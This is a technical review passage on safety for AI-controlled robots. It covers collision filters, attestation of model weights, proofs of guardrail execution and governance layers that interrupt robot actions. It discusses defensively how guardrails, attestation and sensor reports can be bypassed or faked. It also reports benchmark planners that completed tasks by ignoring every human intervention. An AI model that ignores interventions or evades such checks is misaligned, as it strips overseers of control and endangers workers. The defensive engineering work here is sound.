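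Part of the gain seems to come from trusting the tracking more. The baseline assumes that the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, whereas the new methods use the speed the sensors measure. For a person 0.6 metres away, the classical formula allows a robot speed of 0.13 m/s if it assumes they are walking towards the robot, and 1.0 m/s if it assumes they will stay still. The higher speed is much better for production, but the assumption behind it fails if the person takes a step.

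In tests on the real arm, the arm was sometimes still moving towards the person when h was negative. Parma and colleagues explain that h was falling too quickly for the estimate of the person's motion, and that the arm could not reverse at once. It braked or moved away soon afterwards. They suggest a larger C, which would help but would also slow the robot. In the classical formula, raising C from 0.25 to 0.5 metres reduces the speed limit at 1.5 metres from 1.02 to 0.80 m/s.

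### When contact is allowed

SSM is of little use when a worker hands the robot a part, because the two have to be close together. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that an impact stays below a limit for the part of the body it hits. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) shows how to derive a speed limit from a force limit.

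They treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R, the body part has an effective mass m_H, and the spring is the person's tissue, with stiffness k. The force is greatest when the spring is fully compressed. At that moment both masses move at the same speed, and the kinetic energy they have lost is stored in the spring:

½ · m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H) · v² = F²/(2k)

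If F_max is the highest acceptable force, the robot may therefore hit the person at no more than

v_max = F_max · √((m_R + m_H) / (k·m_R·m_H))

where v is the speed relative to the person. The ISO method approximates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the payload. It assigns a forearm 2 kilograms, which is more than the forearm itself weighs, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it.

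A clamped forearm cannot recoil, so m_H becomes infinite and the formula simplifies to F_max/√(k·m_R). The table uses illustrative values of 20 kilograms for the robot's moving mass, 300 newtons for the force limit and 40,000 newtons per metre for the tissue stiffness.

| Situation | Speed limit without a load | Speed limit with a 10 kg load |
|---|---|---|
| Forearm can recoil | 1.16 m/s | 1.11 m/s |
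| Forearm clamped against a bench | 0.47 m/s | 0.34 m/s |

The load barely affects the speed limit when the forearm can recoil, because the lighter forearm moves out of the way. If the forearm is trapped, the load lowers the limit by almost 30%. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 does not use this formula for a trapped forearm. It sets different force limits for brief and sustained contact but models the masses the same way in both cases. The permitted force is at least twice as high for contact lasting less than half a second, but a robot that keeps pressing also has to meet the lower limit for sustained contact.

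The ISO limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Halving the contact area halves the permitted speed, because the same force then produces twice the pressure. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which sharp edges damaged the skin of clamped body parts even though the contact stayed within the ISO limits. They also criticise the standard's reduced-speed mode for treating any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, because a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed.

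This makes power and force limiting awkward for a VLA that picks up whatever it is told to. The integrator can calculate a safe speed for a rounded gripper holding a plastic housing, but the same speed may be dangerous if the robot picks up a screwdriver. Unlike SSM, power and force limiting doesn't require the robot to know where people are, as long as it always moves slowly enough for the worst contact that could occur. Thumm and colleagues combine the two approaches to try to avoid always moving slowly. Their software calculates every position that the person and the robot could reach. The robot keeps its full speed if the two cannot touch, slows down if they can, and slows down further if it could trap someone.

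### Safety filters around VLAs

Several research groups have placed a control barrier function (CBF), used as a safety filter, between a vision-language-action model (VLA) and the robot arm, mainly to stop the robot from hitting objects. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests one with the VLA π0.5. At the start of each run, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, and a depth camera measures its position and size. The filter encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the gripper, wrist and forearm in five more, and keeps the object's ellipsoid apart from the other five. It corrects commands 20 times a second and updates the object's position four times a second.

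Across six simulated conditions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%, while task success hardly changed, from 62.93% to 61.38%. Runs that completed the task without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. These figures use a strict definition of collision, which includes moving the object by more than 1 millimetre. The share of runs with direct contact with the arm fell from 53.85% to 13.17%.

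Agarwal also tested the filter on an SO-101 arm, with a bottle or box in its way. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. There were few runs, but the differences were in the same direction as in the simulation.

The filter is a clear improvement for objects, but it is far from ready to protect people. The simulated obstacles moved at 5 centimetres a second. A person walking at 1.6 m/s is 32 times faster and would cover 40 centimetres between two updates of the obstacle's position. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which tests a different filter, also deliberately uses obstacles that move more slowly than the arm. When Agarwal's solver finds no safe command, the arm executes the VLA's original one. That may be acceptable in a study of bottles and boxes, but near a person the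 arm should stop.

Other filters show similar gains in simulation. All three results below come from tests with π0.5, but the test conditions and definitions of a collision differed, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Filter | Runs without a collision: before → after | Task success: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, gripper only | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Agarwal, gripper, wrist and forearm | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
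| Wilkinson and colleagues, whole arm and held object | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

The filter in the first row comes from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It raised task success because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid or blocked its target. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the software has identified and measured both correctly. The robot still had collisions in 31% of runs, which they attribute to perception errors and to parts of the arm that the filter did not cover, neither of which contradicts the proof.

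*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Without protection for the held object, the share of collision-free runs dropped from 91.2% to 76.7%. The researchers also ran the filter on a real Franka FR3 arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm moved a banana into a bowl twice and kept its distance throughout, but this was a demonstration without a measured failure rate.

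The software removes a box-shaped area around the target from its map of obstacles so that the arm can touch the target. If a worker's hand were inside that area, it would presumably disappear from the map too. This would matter a great deal in the housings cell, because the filter is most needed when a worker's hand is in the bin, next to the housing that the robot is about to grasp.

Filters can also prevent a robot from finishing its job. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its filter avoided disturbing other objects in 97.38% of simulated runs, but the robot completed the task safely in only 59.38%. In another 38%, it was safe but didn't complete the task. Hu and colleagues suggest that the filter can push the arm into positions that the VLA rarely saw in training, and that the model then can't continue the task. This is good for safety, but a plant manager who sees the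 robot stall in about a third of its cycles will be tempted to loosen the filter.

### What the guarantees assume

The proofs behind SSM and CBFs depend on the accuracy of the numbers the software receives. Thumm and colleagues list their assumptions unusually clearly. The sensors must measure people's positions within a known error and delay, no body part may approach faster than 1.6 m/s, and the robot must follow its planned path within a known error. They also assume that people don't actively move into a painful contact. Finally, the software must have a map of every surface against which the robot could trap someone, and moving a bench can make that map wrong.

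Tracking is usually the weakest of these. A filter can't keep the robot away from someone the cameras miss, and a frozen image like those in Suh and colleagues' tests could hide a person for as long as it lasted. The filter should therefore treat any area without a recent image as occupied.

Braking performance is easier to measure but changes with the load and the arm's position. Parma and colleagues use a single value, 2.5 m/s², and don't state the payload. If a heavy part reduced the deceleration to 2.0 m/s², a robot approaching at 1.02 m/s from 1.5 metres away, which the formula allows, would stop less than 4 centimetres from the person instead of 25. An integrator should therefore use the deceleration measured with the heaviest permitted load and the arm in its least favourable position.

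Timing causes problems because the simplest proofs treat control as continuous, while a computer works in steps. Parma and colleagues' software had 2 milliseconds for each step and missed that deadline in 0.0004% of them, which at 500 steps a second is about one miss every eight minutes. After a miss, the controller repeats its previous command. One repetition moves an arm travelling at 1 m/s by only 2 millimetres, so it matters more how many misses can occur in a row, which the published percentage doesn't show. The filter also has to come after any software that smooths the VLA's movements, because smoothing can turn a safe command back into an unsafe one.

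Even a perfect proof would not certify the computer that runs the filter. Parma and colleagues wrote their filter in Python and ran it on a desktop processor under Ubuntu, which is reasonable for research. The proof shows that the equations keep the robot safe if the computer solves them correctly and on time. It does not cover how often the memory corrupts a value, another program takes up the processor, or the operating system crashes. Without those failure rates, the filter has the same certification gap as the Unitree G1's balancing software.

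A plant can still use such a filter alongside a certified scanner and safety controller. The certified devices enforce a simple speed limit for each zone, while the CBF runs on an ordinary computer and steers the arm so that it rarely reaches those limits. The robot then stops less often, and people's safety doesn't depend on the ordinary computer.

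## Proving which software and model a robot is running

A safety margin of 0.25 metres protects people only while the robot is using it. If someone changes the setting to 0.05 metres, the software keeps running, but the arm may stop 20 centimetres closer to a person. Test results likewise apply only to the version tested, and nobody can tell by watching the arm whether its vision-language-action model (VLA) is that version.

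Attestation, the signed evidence that Omega uses to identify software in the cloud, can close much of this gap. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. A device called the attester produces the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values and signs a result, which the relying party uses to make a decision. In one of the document's examples, hazardous equipment accepts commands only from devices that comply with a policy.

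### From start-up to permission to move

Suppose the VLA that packs housings runs on a computer attached to the robot. A plant controller coordinates the cell and lets the arm follow the VLA's commands only while the robot holds a valid result covering five items.

| Item | Who supplies the approved value | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware of the robot controller | Robot maker | Altered braking code |
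| Model weights | Model supplier | A smaller or more coarsely rounded model |
| Adapter (extra weights trained for one job) | Model supplier or integrator | The adapter for a different product |
| Configuration | Integrator | A different camera calibration or control rate |
| Safety parameters | Integrator | A moved zone boundary |

The check works as follows:

1. The computer measures its software as it starts. The first program, which sits in read-only memory, calculates a hash of the next one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Each program hashes the next before starting it, and the robot software finally hashes the model weights, the adapter and the settings.
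2. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
3. A security chip signs a report containing the measurements and the random number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the number, and compares the measurements with the approved values.
5. If everything matches, the verifier signs a result with an expiry time. The robot stores this result and presents it to the plant controller, much as a traveller presents a passport.

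The security chip is often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can't overwrite the registers that hold the measurements. It can only extend them:

new register value = hash(old register value, new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measured component and the order they loaded in. A tampered program can't erase its own hash, because the previous program recorded it first.

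No earlier program measures the program in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's account of it. Engineers call such a component a root of trust. One of the several computers in a robot cell can collect the others' reports and send them on together. In this example, the AI computer would do this for the robot controller and the safety controller.

Sokolov (2026) tested the central steps in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. An unchanged system with a fresh challenge received the verdict "Attested". When he changed the measurement representing the AI model, the verdict became "Contested", and when he replayed an old report, it became "Expired". The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM and a made-up fingerprint instead of a real model file, so it confirms the logic but provides little evidence of how well real hardware resists attack. Sokolov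 also notes that many systems could pass attestation without measuring the model, because including it takes extra engineering work.

Some checks called attestation are much weaker. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a check of an agent's model, tools and instructions before the agent runs. The simulation does the comparison within a single program and produces no signed report. On a real robot, malware that controlled that program could change the result.

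Even a properly signed report can contain old measurements. The random number proves that the chip signed the report recently, but the computer may have measured its software long before that. Birkholz and colleagues give a way to work out the real age:

age of measurement = time from challenge to result + time from measurement to signature

If a robot last started three weeks ago, its measurements are three weeks old, even if it answers a challenge in 0.2 seconds. They might not show a change an attacker made to the running software yesterday. To update them, a plant can restart the robot every day or have it hash the model again during breaks, but hashing a large model takes too long to do before every movement.

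### When the result runs out

A plant has to decide in advance what happens when the verifier is unreachable. Suppose each verification result is valid for 60 minutes and the robot renews it every 10 minutes. If the verifier fails just before a renewal, the robot can keep working for another 50 minutes, which is enough time to restart a server.

But a longer validity period helps an attacker. If someone tampers with the robot and it fails its next check, it can keep presenting its last passing result until that result expires. The verifier should therefore report failed checks directly to the plant controller, which can then cancel the earlier result immediately.

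Once the robot no longer has a valid result, the plant controller should stop accepting commands from the VLA. The arm may be holding a housing at that moment, so a short conventional program that engineers have tested in advance could put the housing down and move the arm to its resting position. The light curtain and the emergency stop must work whether or not the robot has a valid result, and a valid result must never override a stop.

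It is better not to run out of time in the middle of a task. If a packing cycle takes 30 seconds and clearing the arm can take another 20, the plant controller should not start a cycle when less than 50 seconds remain. A humanoid pulling a loaded cart across a hall would need a much larger reserve.

A robot also needs a different response from an office computer. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware timer that forces a computer to restart if it stops receiving fresh results. This works well for freeing a machine from malware that blocks updates, but a robot should restart only after it has reached its safe state, especially if it needs power to stay upright.

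Approved updates cause a more routine problem. Any change to the model changes its hash, so a robot with a legitimate new version fails the check until the verifier has the new approved value. If a model supplier updates 40 robots overnight without telling the plant, none of them will run in the morning. This is irritating but correct, because nobody has tested the new version in those cells.

A sensible order is to test the update in one cell, add its hash to the approved values, update the other robots, and then remove the old hash. The last step is easy to forget, but if the old hash stays approved, an attacker can reinstall the old version and exploit flaws that the update fixed.

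The verifier should also approve combinations of versions. Two approved versions of each of the five items make 32 possible combinations, and the integrator may have tested only two of them. A new adapter on an old model might load without an error and still make the arm move badly.

### Why the verifier may belong in the plant

A verifier in the supplier's cloud is convenient because the supplier knows the correct hashes and can update them centrally. But if the internet connection is down for longer than a verification result stays valid, the plant stops, even if the VLA runs locally and nothing is wrong with it.

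Attestation reports are also sensitive. Birkholz and colleagues warn that these reports can show an attacker which devices run vulnerable firmware. Plants that keep their robot programs on the premises, as AKE's customers do, may not want to send out regular inventories of their machines either.

Another reason is that a manufacturer can confirm that a chip is genuine, but not who has it. It made thousands of such chips, and an attacker may have some of them. Birkholz and colleagues therefore suggest that owners may want to run their own service that vouches only for devices they own. An on-site verifier could then reject a genuine robot computer that does not belong to the plant.

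The supplier can still sign the approved values and send them to the plant ahead of time, so the on-site verifier needs no outside connection for daily work. The verifier can run on the same machine as the plant controller, which removes the network between them. However, an attacker who takes over that machine controls both the check and the decision.

The drawback of an on-site verifier is that the plant checks itself. Sokolov's main objection to records produced by an operator's own software is that the operator is both witness and suspect, and an accident investigator might object to an on-site verifier for the same reason. A robot can send its evidence to two verifiers, so a plant could use the on-site one to control the arm and an outside one to convince other people. Production need not stop if the outside verifier is unavailable.

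### Which model ran, and on which image

Attestation can show that the approved VLA was on the computer, but not that it produced a particular command. If the arm swings towards a worker, investigators can't use attestation to rule out that the command came from another program on the same machine.

Proof of execution goes further by tying an output to the program that produced it. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier names a function and sends a challenge, the device runs the function without interference, and protected hardware signs the program, input settings and output together. In the paper's system, the function itself also reads the sensor, so a valid proof shows that the named model processed a reading from that sensor and produced this output, though the reading may still be misleading.

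On a small microcontroller, VECODI added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to a computation of 1,161 milliseconds. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds, which Kiri and colleagues leave out of the 0.07% because an ordinary system would also have to sign its output. For a robot that doesn't currently sign anything, both steps would add delay.

The model was also only 76 kilobytes. The balancing network in Figure's humanoids has 10 million parameters, so even at one byte each it would be about 130 times as large. VECODI also switches off interrupts, the signals that let urgent tasks break in, while the model runs. On a processor that also had to exchange data with an arm every millisecond, this would block more than 1,100 exchanges in a row. The design could suit a small smart sensor, but a robot's main controller couldn't use it.

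*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes a system that lets urgent tasks interrupt a program while protecting the program's data and ensuring that it resumes at the right instruction. The verifier can also see from the proof where each interruption occurred and how long it lasted. This is useful for robots because a correct command can still be dangerous if another program has delayed it. The prototype ran on a microcontroller alongside unmodified FreeRTOS, a common operating system for small devices.

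Both systems rely on protected hardware. A purely mathematical proof does not, but it takes far more computation. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved that a language model with 32 billion parameters had processed a sequence of 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) exactly as specified. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, and proofs generally took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation being proved. Checking this proof took 19 seconds on one processor core.

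Sable's ratio of proving time to computing time may not hold exactly for a VLA, but it gives an idea of the scale. π0 runs twice a second, for up to 100 milliseconds each time, so each second of robot operation involves up to 0.2 seconds of computing. At Sable's ratio, proving all of it would take 8 to 10 seconds, and one robot would need eight to ten graphics processors to keep up. Even then, each proof would arrive four or five seconds after the command, too late to be used in deciding whether the arm may move. After an accident, investigators could use such proofs to examine a few selected seconds of operation, provided the plant had saved the inputs.

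Ordinary AI calculations can give slightly different results on different hardware, so Solberg had to convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. The converted model's most likely token matched the original's in only 86.3% of positions. A robot company that used this method would have to repeat its tests, because the model it could prove a robot was running would differ from the one it had tested.

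Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the computation, so Solberg recommends the current version for models whose weights are public. He describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights. It handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor, but under its default policy each proof checks only one token of the reply.

### What a valid proof does not say about safety

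A company could also prove that a safety check ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a proof for online agents. They ran the agent in protected cloud hardware together with a guardrail, software that screens the agent's messages or actions. The hardware signs a statement that ties each response to the guardrail's code. Users can therefore learn which guardrail ran even if the agent is kept secret.

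In simulated attacks, the system caught every change to guardrails, signed statements and responses. The protected hardware made guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower on average, and each signed statement took about 100 milliseconds. That is fine for a chatbot, but a separate statement for every chunk of movements would roughly double π0's response time, so it would make more sense to cover many chunks with one signature.

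Jin and colleagues say that their method "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". One guardrail they used caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and the proof was equally valid for the messages it missed. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and search for ways around it. If the program around the guardrail has a flaw, the agent may be able to bypass the check.

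Similarly, a company could prove that the approved control barrier function (CBF) filter processed every command, but not that the cameras gave it the right positions. A poisoned model passes attestation as long as its hash is on the approved list. Attestation shows that the plant is running what somebody approved, so its value depends on how carefully the approver tested it.

### Technicians, spare parts and old machines

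Factory technicians have to open cabinets, connect laptops and replace parts. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) describes how an attacker with access during maintenance could install firmware that changes safety limits or disables protective functions. Measured start-up would reveal the new firmware, unless the same person could also add its measurement to the approved values. The plant should therefore have different people install firmware and update the approved values.

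Most changes during maintenance are legitimate. If a camera breaks overnight and the verifier doesn't recognise the spare a technician fits, the cell stays idle. If the only way to restart production is to switch attestation off, somebody will probably do that and forget to switch it back on. Plants can avoid this by registering spare parts when they arrive, and by letting a supervisor approve an unregistered part for one shift, with the robot running at reduced speed.

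A gripper's security chip can identify the gripper but can't detect what someone has bolted to its fingers. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026) point out in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* that a device can contain authentic chips and still have malicious modifications. Physical checks can detect some of these modifications on a robot. At the start of a shift, the arm could photograph a fixed target to check the camera's position, weigh its empty gripper, and close the fingers on a block of known size. These checks also catch wear and accidental damage, which no signature can detect.

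A robot's reports also need independent confirmation. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) considers attackers who use a compromised third-party software package to change a robot's movements while reporting normal-looking camera images and joint positions. A plant should include every third-party package in its measurements, and an independent sensor in the cell would help reveal false reports.

Many plants also have older robots that weren't designed for attestation. A new computer placed in front of an old controller can prove what software it is running and block unauthorised commands, but it can't prove what the controller is running. If it requests a copy of the controller's program, altered firmware could return the approved program while running a different one. For such machines, a locked cabinet, sealed ports and regular reinstallation from a trusted copy may offer more protection than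 weak attestation. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a sturdy housing is the only real isolation for some very simple devices.

New robots can also become harder to verify as they age. Some devices identify themselves using a physical unclonable function, which relies on tiny manufacturing differences in a chip instead of a stored secret key. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi warn that heat, voltage changes and ageing can alter the chip's responses, so a healthy robot might eventually fail to identify itself. A robot can also outlive the company that publishes its approved values. The plant should keep its own signed record of the last tested configuration so it can keep checking the robot without the supplier.

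### Component lists and security certificates

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not what is in it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a software product's components and their versions. If researchers find a flaw in an image-processing library, the plant can use the SBOM to find which releases of the robot software contain it, and attestation to find which of its robots are running those releases.

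For an AI-controlled robot, the list should also name the base model, the adapter and, as far as possible, the sources of the training data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in robots that use foundation models, includes adapters and third-party models among the components that attackers may compromise before the robot receives them. With a complete list, the plant can identify which robots to stop when a supplier discovers a problem, although the list doesn't make the components safe.

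Buyers can also look for certification to IEC 62443-4-2, a security standard for individual components of industrial control systems, such as controllers, network devices and software. Its requirements cover user identification, access rights, system integrity, confidentiality, control of data flows, response to security events, and availability. Security Level 2 (SL2), the second of four levels, addresses deliberate attacks by people with simple means and ordinary skills. It is unrelated to SIL 2, which is a rating for the reliability of safety functions.

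Techman Robot (2026) announced in October that its TM AI Cobot S Series had received an SL2 certificate after an assessment by the testing company DEKRA. This is useful evidence that the product has appropriate security features. But the certificate applies to the product, and a plant can still configure a robot badly, leave a default password in place or connect it to an insecure network. The certificate also doesn't show that the robot's AI makes good decisions, or that a particular robot still runs approved software three years later. The plant needs tests to check the AI's decisions and attestation to check which software the robot is running.

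### Replaceable signatures

All these signatures rely on mathematics that may not stay secure for the robot's whole service life. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST (Anthropic, 2026). They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and a robot bought today may need the same change.

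An attacker who could forge signatures could write their own attestation results or disguise malicious firmware as an official update. The robot uses its old signature algorithm to check the update that installs a new one, so the plant has to replace a weak algorithm while its signatures can still be trusted. The security chip, the verifier and the plant controller all have to support the new algorithm. Before buying a robot, a plant should ask which signature checks are stored in read-only memory, since no software update can replace those.

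## Permission, interruption and records for robot actions

A robot running the software its owners approved can still start a job that someone cancelled a minute ago. Attestation won't prevent this because the software hasn't changed, and a light curtain won't because nobody is near the arm. The plant also needs a runtime governance layer, which is software between the AI agent and the robot that permits, monitors, interrupts and records actions.

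### From a request to a finished action

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, describe such a layer in detail. The agent doesn't command the robot directly. It requests a registered skill, such as grasping an object. Each skill has a short machine-readable description of what must be true before it starts, what should be true afterwards, which permissions it needs, how risky it is, how to undo it and where it may run. The layer has six components:

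1. **Admission** checks whether the robot may use this skill in this setting. It can accept the request, reject it, postpone it or refer it to a person.
2. **The policy check** looks at the particular object, place, speed and force. It can also modify a request, for example by slowing a grasp in a workspace that people share.
3. **The watcher** compares the movement with the policy while the robot is carrying it out.
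4. **Recovery** chooses what to do after a failure, such as a limited number of retries or a return to an earlier safe position.
5. **Human override** lets people approve an action beforehand, interrupt it or take over.
6. **The log** records each request, decision, alert and intervention.

This works well for a planner that calls functions, but less well for a vision-language-action model (VLA), because a VLA produces continuous movement with no separate skills to admit. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting the model's speed and workspace, or letting a planner call the VLA as one skill. With the second option, speed limits and safety functions must still constrain the movement within each call.

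The layer itself adds little delay. In simulation, the checks before an action took less than a microsecond, and the researchers expect each message between programs on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds. That is far faster than Omega's policy engine.

### What 1,000 simulated trials showed

Qin and colleagues simulated a UR5e arm on a mobile base and compared their layer with five alternatives, using 1,000 trials for each. Half included an unauthorised request. In the others, something went wrong during a permitted action, such as excessive force or a person coming close. Another experiment tested recovery from failures such as a missed grasp.

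| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during movement | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the start | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Filter modelled on AutoRT | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Filter modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
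| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

AutoRT and RoboGuard are earlier systems that screen a robot's plan before it starts, and the researchers rebuilt both methods for the comparison. The full layer intercepted no more unauthorised actions than these two filters did. It did better only after the robot started moving, when the filters no longer check anything.

The 61.3% detection rate is little evidence of how well real sensors would work, because the simulated watcher noticed each violation with a preset probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the setting. Those probabilities average 0.60, so the result is close to what the researchers had put in. Detection also can't explain the whole fall in unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%, because unsafe continuation was only 79.6% even when the researchers set the detection probability to zero.

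The watcher detected a person coming too close just 24.8% of the time, mainly because it responded to people only in the setting marked as shared. Qin and colleagues call this a calibration problem, but a person may be in most danger where nobody expects one, such as a technician inside a fenced cell. The independent safety channel has to protect that technician whatever the setting in the governance software.

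In the main test, 17 of 507 unauthorised actions got through. At that rate, if a robot made 2,880 requests a day and one in a thousand were unauthorised, one would get through about every ten days. The researchers also prove that no command can reach the robot without passing both admission and the policy check. The proof covers only whether a check took place, so it is consistent with the 17 failures, where the check reached the wrong verdict. It also assumes that the layer is the only route to the robot. In a factory, a technician's handheld controller or a second program on the network may provide another.

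The layer hasn't been tested in physical trials, so nobody knows how it would handle a slipping gripper, a late message or an ambiguous camera image. It rejected no legitimate requests in simulation, where the line between permitted and forbidden was clear, but its designers expect some false rejections in practice. The experiment is good evidence that checking a plan in advance isn't enough, but a plant can't use the experiment's percentages to estimate the risk in a real cell.

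*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from much the same team, tested four planners in 125 simulated household scenarios. The planner with a governance layer scored 0.94 out of 1 for governance and completed 69.6% of its tasks. The other three scored 0.58 to 0.72 and completed 88% to 90%.

The gap overstates the drawback of governance, because almost half of it comes from the 25 scenarios in which a person intervened, sometimes to stop the task. Two planners completed all 25 of those tasks by ignoring every intervention, which a plant manager would probably not count as success. Other parts of the gap are real losses in performance. When a skill changed version in the middle of a task, the governed planner always detected the change but scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plan.

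### Safe but unauthorised, authorised but unsafe

*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) shows how an action can be physically sound and still be forbidden. It simulates excavators that carry more than a tonne of soil to an approved dump site. In one test, the site closed after the software had approved the movement but before the machine began it. Three controllers dumped the full load there anyway, because the movement was still feasible and passed their checks. A fourth, which checked whether the permission was still current, held the load and finished the job after the site reopened.

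In the opposite case, the pick is approved but a worker's hand is in the bin. The safety channel has to stop the arm regardless of the approval.

Gill-Lakhowal points out that withdrawn permission also differs from a fault. After a fault, the plant may not be able to rely on the motors or sensors to finish in an orderly way. When permission ends because a customer has cancelled an order, the equipment still works, and there is usually time to put things down properly.

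*ARC-2* (2026) makes the same distinction with a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Stopping halfway could cause the injury that the governance rules are supposed to prevent. Its protocol first reduces the robot's speed and freedom to act, then lets it continue the current action until it reaches a safe intermediate state. Power can still be cut immediately if the robot breaks a hard safety limit.

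### A heavy part halfway between two fixtures

Suppose an arm lifts 15-kilogram metal castings out of a machining fixture and places them in an inspection fixture. Each cycle takes ten seconds, and the arm carries each casting at 0.5 metres per second. Permission ends while a casting is halfway between the two fixtures.

A robot that freezes while holding a 15-kilogram load leaves it hanging in the air until somebody comes to deal with it, so freezing may be less cautious than it seems. The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* summarises experiments from the RECOLL project in which the most dangerous error state for the operator was a robot that had stopped with a load in an area where a person might be.

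The integrator therefore adds a padded stand below the middle of the path and approves an exit for every phase of the cycle.

| Phase | Length | Approved exit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to the machining fixture, empty | 2 s | Slow down, stop and hold position |
| Closing the gripper on the casting | 1 s | Open the gripper and back away |
| Lifting the casting out | 1 s | Lower it back into the machining fixture |
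| Carrying it across | 4 s | Move slowly to the stand and put it down |
| Lowering it into the inspection fixture | 1 s | Finish lowering it, then release it |
| Moving away, empty | 1 s | Stop once the gripper is clear |

How the arm should stop a task can depend on why permission was withdrawn. If a supervisor has closed the inspection fixture because a technician is about to work on it, the arm must not finish lowering the casting there. It should lift the casting again and take it to the stand. If the machining fixture is closed, the arm can't return a casting there either.

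A single undo action for each skill would not be enough. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* gives "release and retract" as the undo action in its sample description of a grasping skill. That is sensible while the casting is still in its fixture, but halfway across the cell the robot would drop the 15-kilogram casting onto whatever was below.

In the excavator simulation, a controller that carried on when the site closed during dumping put up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil in the wrong place. Braking reduced the amount released during the stop to at most 0.29 cubic metres, and curling the bucket back reduced it to at most 0.12.

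An exit is also a movement, so it needs its own permission. Engineers can grant this in advance to a short conventional program that may move the arm only slowly and only along the approved routes. The program has to run in the cell, since the original permission may have been withdrawn because the cloud planner is unreachable. If a person enters during the exit, the safety channel stops the arm wherever it is, so the gripper should keep its hold without power.

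Many production machines already have defined ways to pause or stop. PackML, which the OPC Foundation describes as a standard state model for automated machines, includes states such as holding, stopping and aborting. Gill-Lakhowal advises plants to verify that these states cover what an autonomous robot might be doing. A "holding" state can signal to the rest of the line that the robot has paused, but an engineer still has to decide where the casting should be during the pause.

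#### How long withdrawal takes to reach the motors

The arm begins its approved exit only when the withdrawal of permission reaches it. Suppose the message takes 50 milliseconds to reach the cell, and the governance layer and the robot controller each need another 10. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 3.5 centimetres before it starts to respond. If a VLA has already sent half a second of movements and the robot finishes them first, the delay grows from 70 to 570 milliseconds and the arm travels more than 28 centimetres.

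Numbering the permissions solves the problem of old commands. In *NavGPT-3* (2026), which describes software for robots that navigate, every command carries the number of the permission under which the software issued it. Withdrawing or replacing a permission raises the current number, and the robot accepts a command only if

number on the command = current permission number

so movements still waiting in the queue become invalid at once. A protective stop also stays in force until something explicitly clears it. To resume, the robot has to update its picture of the surroundings and obtain a new permission.

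A withdrawal message can also get lost, so permission to move should expire unless the governance layer keeps renewing it. If each renewal lasts one second and the connection fails just after one, the arm can travel another half a metre before the exit begins. A shorter period reduces that distance, but brief network problems will then send more castings to the stand.

#### Withdrawing permission at random points

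Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. For the castings, testers would use the heaviest permitted load and keep people out of the cell. They would measure how long the arm takes to respond, what route it follows and where the casting ends up. They should also check that no old command gets through afterwards and that the robot doesn't restart without new permission.

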